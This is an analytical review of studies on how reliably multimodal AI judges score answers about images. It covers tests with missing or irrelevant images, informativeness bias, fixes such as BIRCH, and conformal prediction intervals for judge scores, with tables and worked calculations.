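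One sample asks for the sum of the numbers along a spiral, with the sum restarting from zero after every 5. The answer was 6, because 1, 2 and 3 followed the last 5. GPT-5.1 gave this answer 10 out of 10 both with the picture and with a black rectangle in its place. With the rectangle, its feedback still confirmed that only 1, 2 and 3 came after the last 5 in the image. An explanation that refers to the image therefore doesn't prove that the judge used it. In another sample, a photograph of elephants replaced a page of accounts. An open Qwen3-VL model mentioned the elephants in its feedback but treated them as irrelevant to whether the answer had completed the task.

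Lee, Park and Im also average the nine results into one reliability figure. This average needs careful interpretation because a judge that gave every answer a 7 would still score 4/9, or 0.44, with a BD of 0 and a BC of 1. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.57, not far above that. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro shared the top score of 0.869.

Extended reasoning usually helped. It raised Claude Opus 4.5's overall figure from 0.815 to 0.858 and that of the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 0.670 to 0.747. Flash-Lite's figure for black images rose from 0.113 to 0.391. The one exception was Qwen3-VL-8B, whose overall figure was 0.655 for the reasoning version and 0.738 for the ordinary one. The effect of reasoning was smaller than the differences between model families. On black images, Claude Opus 4.5 without extended reasoning reached 0.539, far better than GPT-5.1 with its reasoning effort set to high.

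The researchers ran the experiment three times. On average, the variance of a judge's scores was 0.8 between runs and 6.1 between samples. A variance of 0.8 means a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, much less than the drop one would expect when the image disappears. The judges that overlooked the black image therefore seem to have done so consistently. Repeating the same prompt would mostly repeat the error, and averaging over several wordings can reduce it only if the wordings lead to different errors.

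### Weaknesses of the design

In the black-image results, any high score counts as a fault, but the answers to some questions can be guessed from the wording alone. In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether a building used for large-scale logistics is more likely to have a facade of textured brick or smooth metal panels. A sensible person could pick the metal panels without a picture, so a judge could reasonably give that answer a fairly good score. The human reviewers were supposed to reject such questions, but evidently missed some.

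Deleting the question is an even weaker test. In the paper's example, the answer says that the size on a shirt's tag is medium and identifies the shirt by its white lettering on black. A reader can infer the question from this and check the answer against the image. This probably explains why even Gemini 3 Pro, which did very well on the other alterations of this kind, had only 0.278.

The judges also had to give a number when there was nothing to grade, so Lee, Park and Im repeated the experiment with three judges that could answer "N/A". GPT-5 mini did so for 87% of the samples when both the image and the question were removed, but for only 9% when just the image was blacked out. They drop the abstentions, find that the overall figures barely change, and conclude that the original design was sound. But abstaining is the right response to missing evidence, and dropping those samples leaves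 mainly the ones the judge got wrong. If each abstention counts as a full success, GPT-5 mini's figure rises from 0.34 to roughly 0.89 with both missing, but only from 0.11 to about 0.20 with just the image missing. The requirement to give a score therefore explains most of the failure when both are missing, but little of it when only the image is.

The BD also gives a lot of weight to small drops at the bottom of the scale. A drop from 2 to 1 counts as 1.0, while a drop from 10 to 9 counts as 0.11. Rises count as zero, so they don't offset the drops, and random variation alone raises the BD, most of all for a judge that gives many low scores.

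Random variation has the opposite effect on the BC. If a judge scores an unaltered answer twice and gives it an 8 and then a 7, the BC is 0.86, about the judges' average when a caption was added. Some of the movement in the lower half of the table may therefore be random. Some may also be justified, because the transformations include mirroring an image and turning it upside down, which can change the right answer to a question about left and right. In one of the paper's examples of an added caption, the image is a table of singers and the caption describes a man in a café.

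Instructions can improve some results and worsen others. When Lee, Park and Im told GPT-5 mini to break the task into criteria and inspect the image, question and answer in turn, its figure rose from 0.111 to 0.372 for black images and from 0.183 to 0.399 for unrelated images, but fell from 0.995 to 0.852 for unrelated questions. The same instructions helped Qwen3-VL-8B, but a shorter version, which only told the judge to verify all three parts, made LLaVA-Critic-7B worse.

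### Visual changes that raise scores

The BC counts movement in either direction. For someone comparing image generators, an irrelevant change that reliably raises scores is a bigger problem, because it favours whichever generator produces images with that feature. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested for this in text-to-image grading in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*. They made 500 images that matched their instructions to varying degrees, then altered them in ways that don't affect that match, such as changing the brightness, adding a border, or placing boxes or text on the picture.

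All eight judges, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, gave higher average scores to at least some kinds of altered image. In pairwise comparisons, judges also shifted towards the altered image. Larger models were not consistently more resistant than smaller ones from the same family. Telling GPT-4.1 mini to ignore superficial changes had little effect, and having it reason step by step reduced some of the score increases without eliminating them.

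Many of the increases were small, often less than a tenth of a point. The study counts an alteration as successful if it raises the average score for a type of image by any amount, so a judge whose scores only fluctuated at random would show rises about half the time. GPT-4o mini, the most resistant judge by this count, showed rises in about 65% of cases. Some effects, especially those of added text and boxes, were much too large to be due to chance. These effects can matter even when no one is trying to manipulate the judge, because generated posters and diagrams contain text and boxes anyway.

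### A preference for informative answers

An answer about an image can look good for reasons unrelated to the image. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, tested this with pairwise comparisons from the 2024 benchmark by Chen and colleagues and from VL-RewardBench, a set of 1,247 harder pairs. They first measured how much accuracy each judge lost when it didn't receive the image. On the 2024 benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with people on 66.45% of pairs with the image and 65.46% without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from 66.92% to 64.94%, while LLaVA-1.6-34B did about a point better without the image. On VL-RewardBench, including the image raised accuracy by two to four points.

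A small loss doesn't by itself show that a judge is at fault, because the text is sometimes enough to decide, as when one answer is incoherent. The researchers therefore looked for a feature of the text that the judges were relying on and chose informativeness, meaning how much extra material, such as background or an example, an answer offers on top of the bare reply. They showed GPT-4o only the question and the two answers and had it pick the more informative answer, ignoring correctness. On 100 pairs from each benchmark, its choices matched those of human annotators 91% and 94% of the time.

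They then divided the pairs by whether people had preferred the more informative answer, which they did in about 68% of pairs on the 2024 benchmark. As the judge, GPT-4o was right on 85.3% of those pairs and on only 26.3% of the rest. The paper calls this 59-point gap informativeness bias. The gap was 40.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 52.9 for Llama-3.2-Vision-90B. GPT-4o's gap might be inflated because it had also decided which answers were more informative, but LLaVA-1.6-34B's gap was just as wide.

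These figures account for GPT-4o's overall accuracy:

$$0.68 \times 85.3\% + 0.32 \times 26.3\% \approx 66.4\%.$$

If the two kinds of pair are equally common, the same judge gets

$$0.5 \times 85.3\% + 0.5 \times 26.3\% = 55.8\%.$$

The researchers confirmed this by discarding pairs until the two groups were the same size. The judges' accuracy fell to around 55%, slightly better than chance. A rule that always picked the more informative answer, without seeing the image, would be right on about 68% of the original pairs, more than any judge with an ordinary prompt.

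Zou and colleagues consider the balanced figure closer to the judges' real performance, but that depends on which answers the judges will grade. If the informative answers a developer has to grade are right twice as often as they are wrong, a judge can reasonably favour them when it cannot tell from the image which answer is right, so even a good judge would show some gap. A balanced set is a better guide when a model has learned to write detailed answers regardless of whether they are correct, because detail no longer indicates quality. The pairs where people chose the less informative answer may also be harder or contain more labelling mistakes.

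Cases where the judge could answer the question correctly itself are more convincing evidence of a fault. In one case, the question was the name of a park. The first answer was that the name isn't visible, and the second gave a name supposedly inscribed on a bench, though the image shows no such inscription. When the model was asked the question directly, it replied that the image didn't show the name, but as a judge it chose the second answer. The paper gives several such cases but doesn't measure how common they are.

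Informative answers tend to be longer, so this could be the same preference for long answers seen in text-only judges. To check, the researchers had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer with repetition and wordiness, but no new information, until the two were within five words of each other. GPT-4o's gap shrank from 59.0 to 44.6 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 40.6 to 33.7, so length explains part of the effect. The control is imperfect because padding also makes an answer more tedious, and a judge might reject it for that reason.

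### Correcting the answers before comparing them

Since the models could often read the image correctly when asked, Zou and colleagues tested having the judge answer the question first and then compare the two candidates with its own answer. This lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 66.5% to 65.1%. It improved results where the informative answer was wrong, but the judge began to reject true details only because its own answer hadn't mentioned them.

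Their method, BIRCH, avoids this by building the reference out of the candidates:

1. The judge checks each candidate against the image and corrects it. If an answer calls an aircraft a Boeing 747 and the picture doesn't settle the model, the judge changes this to "a commercial airliner" and notes that it can't confirm the exact type.
2. It merges the two corrected answers into a single text, the "anchor", which keeps every detail that survived the check.
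3. It compares the original candidates with the anchor and picks the better one.

The first two steps take one call and the third takes another. In a timing test with a small open model, this raised the time per pair from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds.

On the 2024 benchmark, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.8%, and Llama-3.2-Vision-90B's from 65.3% to 75.1%. Weaker models gained less, about three points for LLaVA-1.6-34B, presumably because they can't correct errors they fail to detect. GPT-4o improved from 85.3% to 90.1% on pairs where people had preferred the more informative answer, and from 26.3% to 45.3%, still below chance, on pairs where they had not. In one remaining failure, the judge copied a wrong number into the anchor, 5.2 million instead of 5,200 million. In another, the anchor was accurate but the judge still chose the wrong answer.

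Before running these tests, the researchers reviewed both benchmarks and changed the human labels they considered mistaken. Some were plainly wrong, such as one where people had preferred an answer describing a single track in the snow when the picture showed many. The researchers scored every method against the same corrected labels, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But the changes moved the labels towards factual accuracy, which BIRCH promotes, so its gain might be smaller on the original labels.

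### Answers with a single visual error

A black rectangle is an extreme case, since in ordinary use the judge has the image and the answer gets one detail wrong, such as a colour or a count. In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested judges on such errors by changing one visual detail in a correct answer and leaving the reasoning intact. The judge had to prefer the original. They also asked the judge directly about the image to find out whether it could see the detail.

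Qwen2.5-VL-7B preferred the wrong version, or failed to separate the two, in 30.5% of cases. In 14.0% it also failed the direct question, so it had misread the image. In the other 16.4% it answered the direct question correctly but still didn't mark the error down. For Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a model trained for judging, these two kinds of error made up 9.4% and 14.1% of cases. In both models, more than half of the errors occurred even though the judge could read the image well enough to answer the direct question. These figures measure how often the failure in the park example occurs, though only for two small open models.

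When the researchers introduced errors into the reasoning as well as the visual detail, the judges detected them much more often, with accuracy above 80%. A judge can therefore do well on a benchmark full of generally poor answers and still miss a colour error in a well-written one.

The same kind of altered answers can also be used to train judges. Park and colleagues built about 3,000 sets of three answers, each with a correct answer, a version with a visual error, and a version with errors in both the visual details and the reasoning. The judge had to rank the three from best to worst, in that order. It was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A perfect ranking received a reward of 1, and each pair in the wrong order reduced the reward by 1/3, so the exact reverse received 0.

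Training raised Flex-Judge's accuracy on answers with a single visual error from 76.6% to 85.7%, mainly by improving its use of visual details it could already read. The share of answers it misjudged despite reading the image correctly fell from 14.1% to 7.6%, and the share it misjudged because it misread the image fell from 9.4% to 6.7%.

However, the test resembles the training data, and agreement with people improved less. On the 2024 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, pairwise accuracy without ties rose from 62.3% to 64.5%. The paper also reports that the average correlation with human scores rose from 0.404 to 0.466, above GPT-4o's 0.439, but those averages don't seem to be comparable. The trained judge's plain mean correlation across the 14 datasets is 0.35, compared with 0.44 for GPT-4o, so the trained judge is probably still behind.

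It is also unclear how much the visual errors in the training data contributed. In a separate comparison, training on ordinary pairs of good and bad answers raised the correlation from 0.404 to 0.454. Using the altered answers instead gave 0.458, and switching from pairs to rankings of three gave 0.476. Most of the improvement in correlation came from training on preferences of any kind.

### Perception in current models

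The judges in these experiments all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models see better. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 more recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, over half of them with an image. The test didn't involve grading, but a judge has to be able to count the mugs in a picture to check an answer about how many there are. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try, Gemini 4 Carbon 95.6% and Claude Fable 5.2 93.4%. Individual people, who attempted one question from each group of four similar ones, got 90.8% right.

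The remaining errors were mostly visual. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving the image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting. Claude Fable 5.2 assigned these causes despite being one of the models tested, but Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the exercise and got 72%. The share depends on the choice of questions. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, which has more questions about things the picture only implies, perception errors accounted for 53% of 8,573 failed attempts and faulty reasoning for 5%. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 questions on visual skills from reading text to tracking objects, also found that current models are consistently weak at tasks people find easy.

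Models are less consistent than their single-try accuracy suggests. Kelly and colleagues counted how often a model answered all four questions in a group correctly on all four of its attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra did so on 90.2% of the groups that test vision, Gemini 4 Carbon on 69.9% and Claude Fable 5.2 on 62.4%. Different models also tended to fail the same questions. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models got the same version wrong. A second judge from another company may therefore misread the same picture.

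Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its consistency from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. A developer who raises a judge's reasoning effort can expect it to catch more arithmetic errors, but not many more miscounted objects.

More accurate visual perception would remove the errors that come from misreading the image, but it would not necessarily help in cases like the park bench, where the model read the image correctly and still chose the wrong answer.

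## Statistical studies: how far a judge's score lies from the human score

When a judge gives an answer 4 out of 5, the human score may be a point or two away, and the 4 alone doesn't show how far. A prediction interval is a range, such as 3 to 5, that should contain the human score with a stated frequency. Researchers usually build these intervals with conformal prediction, which measures the judge's errors on items that people have already labelled and uses those errors to set a range for new items. The method doesn't require access to the model's internals or assumptions about how the model's errors are distributed.

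### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, needs a labelled sample that played no part in building the judge. Let $\hat{y}_i$ be the judge's score for item $i$, $y_i$ the human score and $n$ the number of items. The user picks a tolerable miss rate $\alpha$, such as 0.2 for an 80% interval, and then takes three steps:

1. Compute the error $|\hat{y}_i - y_i|$ for every item in the sample.
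2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this error $\hat{q}$.
3. Give each new item the interval $[\hat{y} - \hat{q},\ \hat{y} + \hat{q}]$, cut off at the ends of the scale.

Here are ten invented cases on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
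| Judge | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Human | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Error | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

In order, the errors are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3. For an 80% interval, $k = \lceil 11 \times 0.8 \rceil = 9$, and the ninth error is 2. If the judge gives a new answer a 4, the interval runs from 2 to 6, which is cut to 2 to 5 because the scale ends at 5. For a 90% interval, $k$ is 10 and $\hat{q}$ is 3, so the same 4 gets an interval from 1 to 5, which is uninformative because it covers the whole scale. With fewer than nine labelled items, $k$ for a 90% interval is larger than $n$, and the interval has to be the whole scale however good the judge is.

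To see why this works, add the new item's unknown error to the ten known ones. Suppose the eleven items are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the ranking, so the chance that it is no larger than the ninth of the known errors is at least 9/11, or 82%. In general,

$$P\bigl(y \in [\hat{y} - \hat{q},\ \hat{y} + \hat{q}]\bigr) \geq 1 - \alpha.$$

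This probability is the interval's coverage. If no two errors are equal, the coverage exceeds the target by at most $1/(n+1)$. Whole-number scores produce many equal errors, so the coverage can be well above the target and the intervals wider than necessary.

Items drawn at random from a single collection are exchangeable. The guarantee fails if the labelled items come from one source and the new ones from another.

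### Results for text-only judges

The plain method handles score bias badly. If a judge always scores exactly one point too high, every error is 1, so the method adds a point on both sides of the score, even though subtracting a point would give the human score every time. More elaborate methods first estimate how the judge's output relates to human scores.

Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared nine such methods on judges that graded summaries and chains of reasoning. The methods took as input the log probability the judge gave to the token for each score from 1 to 5. R2CCP had the best balance of coverage and interval width. It trains a small neural network to turn those five numbers into a probability for every point on a fine grid of possible human scores. It then sets a threshold so that the network gives the true human score a probability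 above it in 90% of the labelled cases. The interval for a new item spans all the grid points with probabilities above the threshold.

The choice of method can greatly change the width of the intervals. On a set of news summaries, GPT-4o mini's fluency scores were about two points from the human scores on average, yet R2CCP gave intervals with an average width of 0.92. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) used the plain method with the same model on a subset of the same summaries, and its average 90% interval for fluency contained 4.99 of the five possible scores. The paper concluded that judges are unreliable on fluency, but the plain method would also give wide intervals to a judge with a large bias that could be fully corrected.

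The narrow intervals from R2CCP don't prove that the judge is good either. Gupta and Kumar point out that nearly all the summaries are fluent. When people give almost every summary a high score, a network can learn to predict a high score without using the judge's output.

Gupta and Kumar also propose using the size of the interval as a warning sign for individual items. Across all their judges and criteria, interval size and error had a rank correlation of 0.576. Within each criterion, the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.34, so most of the overall figure reflects differences between criteria. This is expected with the plain method, because $\hat{q}$ is the same for every item for a given judge and labelled sample, so the size of the interval depends only on how close the score is to an end of the scale.

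Sheng and colleagues also adjust the intervals for whole-number scales. An interval from 2.2 to 3.9 contains only one possible score, 3. Rounding both ends inward keeps that score. Rounding outward gives 2 to 4, which adds two possible scores, so coverage can only stay the same or rise. In their experiments on summaries, the adjustment usually raised coverage by a few points and barely changed the average width.

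They tested what happens without exchangeability by setting the intervals on news summaries and applying them to summaries of dialogues. GPT-4o mini's intervals should have contained 90% of the human scores, but they contained 18% for factual consistency and 86% for coherence. A developer therefore can't safely set intervals using someone else's labelled sample, even one from a task that looks similar.

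In the paper's one small multimodal test, Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored how well generated images matched their prompts, and three people had rated each image. The intervals contained the human score 88% of the time, and their average width was 2.43, about 61% of the 4-point range of a 1-to-5 scale.

### Three multimodal judges on 14 tasks

*VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) is the first systematic study of this kind for multimodal judges. The researchers used 5,717 answers about images, across 14 tasks, from the 2024 benchmark by Chen and colleagues. One person had scored each answer from 1 to 5. The judges were LLaVA-Critic-7B, an open model trained for judging; Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, a general open model; and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each analysed the image and the answer before giving a score, using the same prompt throughout. The researchers set the intervals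 on a random half of the items, tested them on the other half, and repeated this with ten different splits. As in the text-only study, the method needed token probabilities, so it would not work with the newest Gemini models.

The judges' scores matched the human ones exactly in only 32% to 34% of cases, and were within one point in 70% to 76%. People gave a 4 to 1,791 of the items, so the constant judge from the opening section would have matched exactly in 31% of cases and come within one point in 76% if it always answered 4. The real judges' scores did carry some information that a constant lacks, since their correlations with the human scores ranged from 0.303 (Phi-4) to 0.459 (Gemini).

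The next table gives the average difference between the judge's score and the human score. A positive number means the judge's scores were too high on average.

| Human score | Items | LLaVA-Critic | Phi-4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 641 | +1.73 | +1.98 | +0.89 |
| 2 | 707 | +1.21 | +1.13 | +0.43 |
| 3 | 1,263 | +0.79 | +0.34 | +0.23 |
| 4 | 1,791 | +0.10 | −0.35 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 1,314 | −0.74 | −1.04 | −0.87 |
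| All | | +0.38 | +0.08 | −0.05 |

All three judges overrated bad answers and underrated excellent ones. Phi-4's overall bias was only +0.08 because errors of one or two points in opposite directions cancelled out.

Some of this pattern would appear with any imperfect judge, because a judge can only score too high when the human score is 1 and too low when it is 5. The human labels also contribute, since each comes from one person and some of the 1s will reflect an unusually harsh reading. But the judges differ too much for these effects to explain everything. Of the answers that people scored 1, Phi-4 gave 47% a score of 4 or 5, LLaVA-Critic 37% and Gemini 17%. Gemini had a different weakness, a tendency to give extreme scores. Of the answers that people scored 3, it gave 30% a 5 and another 18% a 1.

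### Interval widths by task

With R2CCP and a 90% target, the intervals had an average width of 3.05 for LLaVA-Critic, 3.13 for Phi-4 and 2.85 for Gemini. When Kumar and colleagues ran the method on each task separately, LLaVA-Critic's widths ranged from 2.08 to 3.50, or 52% to 88% of the scale. (The paper divides by 4 in some places and by 5 in others, which is why its abstract has lower percentages.) A selection of tasks:

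| Task | LLaVA-Critic | Phi-4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| AesBench (aesthetics of images) | 2.08 | 1.98 | 2.14 |
| WIT (images that call for background knowledge) | 2.38 | 2.48 | 2.39 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 2.81 | 3.10 | 2.33 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 3.08 | 3.52 | 2.83 |
| MathVista (mathematics) | 3.37 | 3.42 | 3.39 |
| DiffusionDB (AI-generated images) | 3.41 | 3.22 | 3.38 |
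| InfographicsVQA (infographics) | 3.50 | 3.58 | 2.93 |

The order of the tasks by interval width was much the same for every judge. The rank correlation of the widths was 0.93 between LLaVA-Critic and Phi-4 and about 0.8 between LLaVA-Critic and Gemini. The researchers infer that the task determines the width more than the judge does. That holds for the extremes, but Gemini was clearly better on images with text and diagrams, and its intervals for infographics were more than half a point narrower than the others'. The paper's task categories do not fully explain the widths either, since the two aesthetics tasks, AesBench and DiffusionDB, are near opposite ends of the table.

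Human scores in this benchmark are whole numbers, so the researchers also rounded the endpoints of the intervals. Coverage rose from 90% to 98%, which requires outward rounding, although the formula they print rounds inward. The average widths grew to 3.60 for LLaVA-Critic, 3.70 for Phi-4 and 3.41 for Gemini.

The judges' scores made these intervals only slightly narrower than intervals set without a judge. A fixed interval from 2 to 5 for every item has a width of 3 and contains 88.8% of the human scores. Widening it to the whole scale for a random 83% of items raises the average width to 3.83 and the coverage to 98.1%, the same coverage as LLaVA-Critic's rounded intervals. LLaVA-Critic's intervals are about 0.2 points narrower than this baseline. The same calculation gives a reduction of about 0.1 points for Phi-4 and 0.4 for Gemini.

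Some of the remaining width comes from treating all tasks alike. When Kumar and colleagues sorted the tasks into easy, medium and hard groups and gave each group its own threshold, the rounded intervals for easy tasks shrank from 3.55 to 2.96. Those for hard tasks grew from 3.63 to 3.78, and their coverage rose from 96.7% to 98.2%. A developer can do the same if the task type is known in advance and each group has enough labelled items.

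### Ranking and scoring

The paper's title comes from a comparison of these widths with the correlations. On ChartQA, LLaVA-Critic had its highest correlation with the human scores, 0.507, but wide intervals of 3.08. On WIT, it had a correlation of only 0.164 but narrower intervals of 2.38. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a judge can put answers in the right order without being able to give them reliable scores. They measure the difference with a "ranking-scoring gap":

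$$\text{RSG} = |\rho| - \left(1 - \frac{w}{K-1}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation, $w$ the average width and $K$ the number of possible scores. The part in brackets is the share of the scale that the interval rules out. For the two tasks,

$$\text{RSG}_{\text{ChartQA}} = 0.507 - \left(1 - \tfrac{3.08}{4}\right) = 0.507 - 0.230 = +0.277,$$

$$\text{RSG}_{\text{WIT}} = 0.164 - \left(1 - \tfrac{2.38}{4}\right) = 0.164 - 0.405 = -0.241.$$

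The paper interprets a positive gap as a sign that a judge is better at ranking than at scoring, and a negative gap as a sign of the reverse. It found positive gaps for all three judges on infographics, charts and mathematics.

The distinction between ranking and scoring is sound, as the shifted judge in the opening section shows, but this measure doesn't establish it. A correlation and a share of the scale are different kinds of quantity, so a gap of zero has no special meaning. Both also depend on how widely the human scores are spread. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the human scores, then the standard deviation that remains after the best straight-line prediction from the judge's score is

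$$\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

A correlation of 0.507 reduces the spread by only 14%, and one of 0.164 reduces it by 1%. A correlation of about 0.5 should therefore produce wide intervals on ChartQA even without any special failure of scoring. The intervals on WIT are probably narrower because people's scores there are closer together, which also tends to lower the correlation. The judge's skill can hardly explain the narrower intervals, since its scores on WIT are almost unrelated to the human ones.

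"Can rank" also overstates the result. A correlation of 0.5 leaves many pairs in the wrong order, and the judges never compared two answers directly in the study. Its advice to use pairwise comparison where the intervals are wide is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. The original benchmark offers some support for one kind of item. GPT-4V's pairwise choices matched people's best on AI-generated images, a category where all three judges in this study had very wide intervals. But GPT-4V was not one of those three judges, so the contrast is only suggestive.

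### Cleaner labels and an easier task

Kumar and colleagues repeated the analysis on Polaris, a set of 8,726 image captions with human scores averaged over several annotators. LLaVA-Critic's correlation with human scores rose from 0.402 to 0.906 and its exact agreement from 32% to 81%, while its average interval shrank from 3.05 to 0.68, or 17% of the scale. The researchers attribute the improvement to a well-defined task and better labels, but because both changed at once, the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Separating them would require collecting several human scores for the original 14 tasks or using one annotator's score per caption in Polaris.

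The spread of caption quality also changed. On Polaris, LLaVA-Critic agreed with the human score on 99.6% of the captions that people scored 1, but on at most 64% of those with any other score. Its overall agreement was 81%, so at least 47% of the captions must have had a human score of 1. A judge can do well on such a set by spotting captions that are plainly wrong.

Good labels and a single task are not enough by themselves to produce narrow intervals. Phi-4's intervals on Polaris averaged 3.60 in width, even wider than on the original benchmark, though the sample was smaller, at 924 captions. The image-matching test by Sheng and colleagues also had one task and three raters per image, and its intervals were more than three times as wide as LLaVA-Critic's on Polaris. The choice of judge evidently matters more than the paper's conclusion suggests.

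### Overconfident judges with informative probabilities

Gemini 2.5 Flash gave its chosen score a probability above 99% in 83% of cases, although it matched the human score only 32% of the time. LLaVA-Critic did so in 26% of cases and Phi-4 in 43%. Gemini was the worst calibrated of the three by the ordinary standard, yet it had the narrowest intervals.

Conformal prediction does not assume that the judge's probabilities are accurate. It uses them as inputs and learns from the human labels how they relate to human scores. For example, Gemini might give two answers a 4, both with a probability above 99%, but give the score of 2 a probability of one in a thousand for the first answer and one in a hundred thousand for the second. The difference is hard to see on an ordinary scale, but the natural logarithms are −6.9 and −11.5. If answers like the first tend to get lower human scores, the network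 can learn to give them lower intervals.

Kumar and colleagues offer this explanation but don't isolate the effect of Gemini's probabilities. Gemini's scores also had the highest correlation with the human scores, which would narrow the intervals even if its probabilities added nothing. A comparison with intervals based on the score alone would show whether the probabilities help.

The prompt also affected confidence. When LLaVA-Critic had to analyse the image before scoring, the share of scores with more than 99% probability fell from 51% to 26%, and the correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.380 to 0.402.

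Text-only judges are similarly overconfident. Across the 14 models that Tian and colleagues tested, the ECE for stated confidence ranged from 12% for Qwen3-235B to 74% for Mistral-Nemo. This spread mostly reflects differences in accuracy. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, 13 of the 14 models had an average confidence between about 82% and 95%, while their accuracies ranged from 20% to 77%. Weak judges stated nearly as much confidence as strong ones, so stated confidence is a poor guide for choosing a judge.

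A single judge's stated confidence can still help distinguish its better verdicts from its worse ones. GPT-4.1 was right on 63% of all the pairs, but on the 38% of pairs where its stated confidence was within ten points of either end of the scale, it was right 83% of the time. Its stated confidence was still too high, as Gemini's was. Simple recalibration, described later, relies on this difference in accuracy between more and less confident verdicts.

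### Combining several judges

If one judge's probabilities are informative, combining those of three judges might give narrower intervals. Kumar and colleagues fed R2CCP various combinations of judges' probabilities.

| Probabilities from | Average width before rounding |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.85 |
| LLaVA-Critic and Gemini | 3.02 |
| LLaVA-Critic | 3.05 |
| Phi-4 | 3.13 |
| All three | 3.14 |
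| LLaVA-Critic and Phi-4 | 3.18 |

Adding judges to Gemini made the intervals wider. In principle, a network with 15 inputs could learn to ignore the ten extra ones and do as well as with Gemini alone. But it had only about 2,900 labelled items to train on, so it probably fitted accidental patterns in the extra inputs, which is also the researchers' explanation. The result is better evidence of the risk of small labelled samples than of how well panels of judges work, because the study didn't combine the judges by voting or by averaging their scores.

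*Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) combined the intervals themselves, taking a weighted average of the lower ends and of the upper ends of the intervals from three text-only judges. On the coherence of summaries, the three judges' intervals had widths of 2.62, 2.30 and 2.44, and the combined intervals had a width of 2.44. The paper presents the combination as more stable, but averaging the ends of intervals also averages their widths, so the combined intervals can't normally be narrower than those of the best judge.

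Combining models looked more useful in the pairwise study by Tian and colleagues. A majority vote was right on 80.0% of pairs with an ECE of 10.8%, slightly better than the best single model using its stated confidence (77.4% and 11.8%). They then had one model read the others' verdicts, confidence and explanations and make the final choice. When Qwen3-235B made that choice, accuracy rose to 86.3% and the ECE fell to 6.4%. With GPT-4o, accuracy was only 49.7%, far below the majority vote, so the benefit depends on a strong model making the decision.

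The gain is smaller in a fairer comparison with DeepSeek-R1 alone, sampled ten times, which reached 85.4% accuracy with an ECE of 7.2%. On 350 pairs, the difference in accuracy is three verdicts. Judges that make the same errors add little to one another, a problem that the correlation studies measure directly.

None of these experiments combined several wordings of one prompt. The closest evidence comes from Sheng and colleagues, who tried five rewordings with GPT-4o mini. The average width for summary relevance stayed between 2.36 and 2.42. The rewordings may still have scored individual summaries differently, so a prompt ensemble might help.

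### Where the intervals miss

The coverage guarantee is an average over all items, so coverage can differ greatly between groups of items. For LLaVA-Critic, the unrounded intervals contained the human score for 99.7% of the answers that people scored 3, but for only 53.0% of those that people scored 1. Rounding the intervals raised the second figure to 88.9%, still below the target. This is a problem for developers who use the judge to catch bad answers, because the intervals are least reliable for those answers.

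A split by the size of the judge's mistake is even less encouraging. These figures are also for LLaVA-Critic.

| Judge's distance from the human score | Share of items | Average width | Intervals containing the human score | The same after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.6% | 2.98 | 99.8% | 100% |
| 1 | 43.0% | 3.08 | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 16.0% | 3.12 | 84.3% | 99.4% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 3.05 | 25.4% | 91.5% |
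| 4 | 2.0% | 2.89 | 5.7% | 43.3% |

The intervals were no wider when the judge was badly wrong than when it was exactly right. On this benchmark, a developer can therefore use interval width to identify hard tasks, but it is almost no help in identifying individual answers that the judge has misscored.

Coverage is high after rounding because most of the intervals span the whole scale. Of the rounded intervals, 68.8% were longer than 3 points. Since their ends are whole numbers, these intervals must run from 1 to 5, so they always contain the human score. Only 0.5% were 1 point wide or less.

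A developer who needs a single number can use the midpoint of the interval instead of the judge's score. This worked very well for text-only judges with a large bias. Sheng and colleagues cut GPT-4o mini's average error on fluency from 1.98 to 0.49 points. On the multimodal benchmark, LLaVA-Critic's average error fell only from 1.02 to 0.99, because the midpoint of a very wide interval is always close to the middle of the scale.

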